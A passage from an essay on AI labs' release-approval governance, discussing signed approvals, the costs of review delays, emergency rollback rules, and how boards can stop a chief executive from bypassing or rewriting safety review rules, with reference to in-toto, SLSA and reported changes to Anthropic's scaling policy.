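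But a safety case doesn't show that anyone approved it, so labs still need a reliable way to report the decision. People can also sign a long argument without reading it, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. In Anthropic's report, the chapter containing the eight claims runs to more than 60 pages. A lab that requires a document like that for every release should expect some reviewers to read only the summary.

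### Delay, fatigue and emergencies

These checks slow releases, so whether one is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose a day's delay costs a lab $1 million and one relayed approval in 20 is false. A check that takes a full day is worthwhile only if catching a false approval is worth more than $20 million, but for a ten-minute check the threshold is about $140,000. Direct messages and register entries take only minutes, so they are easy to justify even for a lab in a hurry.

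Independent reviewers and new approvals for changed models can cause longer delays. Sometimes the delay is worthwhile. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new advanced models, which shows that a leading lab will accept a long delay. But reviewers can also be slow for no good reason, so a lab could give them five working days and send overdue cases to the board.

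People who have to sign too often may stop paying attention, as the Army's officers did. Labs can reduce the number of human signatures by borrowing from in-toto, which lets machines sign for the steps they carry out. The computer that runs a test can sign a record of the model version and the score, so that people sign only for judgments, such as whether the score is good enough. A release might then need three human signatures instead of thirty.

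SLSA also lets organisations permanently exempt a trusted program from review, such as one that moves code between locations. That may be fine for a simple program, but an AI lab's exemptions should expire, because a small model built next year may be more capable than a large one today.

Urgent fixes need their own rules. If a model starts giving users dangerous instructions, staff should be able to turn it off or restore the last approved version without asking anyone. Installing a new, untested version is riskier, but the lab could allow it if two authorised people sign, enter the change in the exemption register at once, and have the safety group review it within three days. If the group hasn't approved the new version by then, the system goes back to the old one.

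People will be tempted to call ordinary launches emergencies, so the board should see how often staff use the emergency route. Three times a year may be reasonable, but thirty probably means they are using it to avoid review. Under SLSA, a team that switches off a control for a while can no longer claim to have applied it continuously, and has to start counting again. An AI lab could apply the same rule to its release gate.

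### A chief executive who can change the rules

The most serious objection is that a chief executive who can abolish the sign-off requirement may not need to fake a sign-off. In-toto has the same weakness. Torres-Arias and colleagues explain that anyone who controls the project owner's key can rewrite the plan and take over the whole process. They recommend keeping this key offline, since the owner rarely needs it, and requiring several people to sign any change to the plan.

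A lab could give signing keys to three members of a board committee and require two of them to sign before anyone changes the release rules. An executive who wanted to skip a review would then have to persuade two directors, whereas before he might have needed to mislead only one engineer.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. This procedure doesn't keep the rules strict. Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It published a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*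 reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause, partly because executives saw little sense in binding only themselves while competitors kept advancing quickly.

Critics can reasonably object to that decision, but it wasn't a false sign-off claim. Employees could read the new policy and knew which promises no longer applied. If an executive has to change the rules openly, he faces questions he could avoid by telling one colleague that a model is exempt.

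An executive might also replace the reviewers. If only a board committee can dismiss them, he has to give the committee a reason, and the reviewers can give their side. This could protect the company too. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasons for firing three safety researchers. Outsiders would find those reasons easier to accept if an independent committee had examined the evidence first.

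A board's formal powers help only if it can use them. OpenAI's directors fired Altman, but staff threatened to leave and he was reinstated within days. A committee that blocks a popular release could face the same threat.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that once models can automate AI research, labs will probably need internal controls that even the chief executive can't bypass. Anthropic was writing about misuse of models inside the company and doesn't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but the same reasoning applies to release approvals.

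If the chief executive, the board and the reviewers all want to release a model without review, no internal review design will stop them. Only someone outside the lab can then intervene, such as a regulator with the power to demand the records. SLSA acknowledges that its guidelines have a similar limit. They can reduce the risk from insiders at an organisation that users already trust, but they don't deal with an organisation that sets out to produce harmful software.
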